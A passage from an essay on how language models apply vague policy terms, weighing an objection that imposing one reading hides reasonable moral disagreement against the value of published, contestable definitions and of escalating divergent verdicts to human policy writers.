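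The objection raised by Gur-Arieh and colleagues would still apply even if every model agreed. They discuss an experiment in which models judged scenarios against principles written by Anthropic and often reached different verdicts. The researchers who ran it proposed tighter rules to reduce the disagreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement reflected reasonable moral differences, and that agreement might have been worse because it would have hidden them.

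One reply is that somebody often has to decide. A moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up, and a foundation that reports its DEI spending must count some projects and not others. If nobody defines the term, the model will still apply some reading, but nobody can see it. Because Ruth's definition is written down, a grant holder can argue that an exclusion is unfair or that she misapplied the definition. Gur-Arieh and colleagues partly agree with this reply. They say models must frequently choose one reading to be useful, and they object only when the choice leads to one of the harms.

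The reply is strongest when an accountable person has to decide many cases, publishes the definition and lets people appeal. If the definition stays in a hidden system prompt, outsiders can contest it no more easily than if there were none. Writing a definition also doesn't give its author the authority to impose it, as the ruling against DOGE showed.

The objection is stronger when nobody needs a decision. A pupil who asks about the green light would learn more from several readings than from one. The vagueness of a political slogan such as "we are the 99%" can unite people with different complaints, and a precise definition could divide them.

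The objection also applies to borderline cases, because the model still makes the hardest decisions even when it has a definition. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system that tests each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy. Ruth could do this with the paraphrases she has already written. It would miss doubtful cases where the model gives the same answer for every paraphrase, so grant holders would still need a way to challenge their labels.
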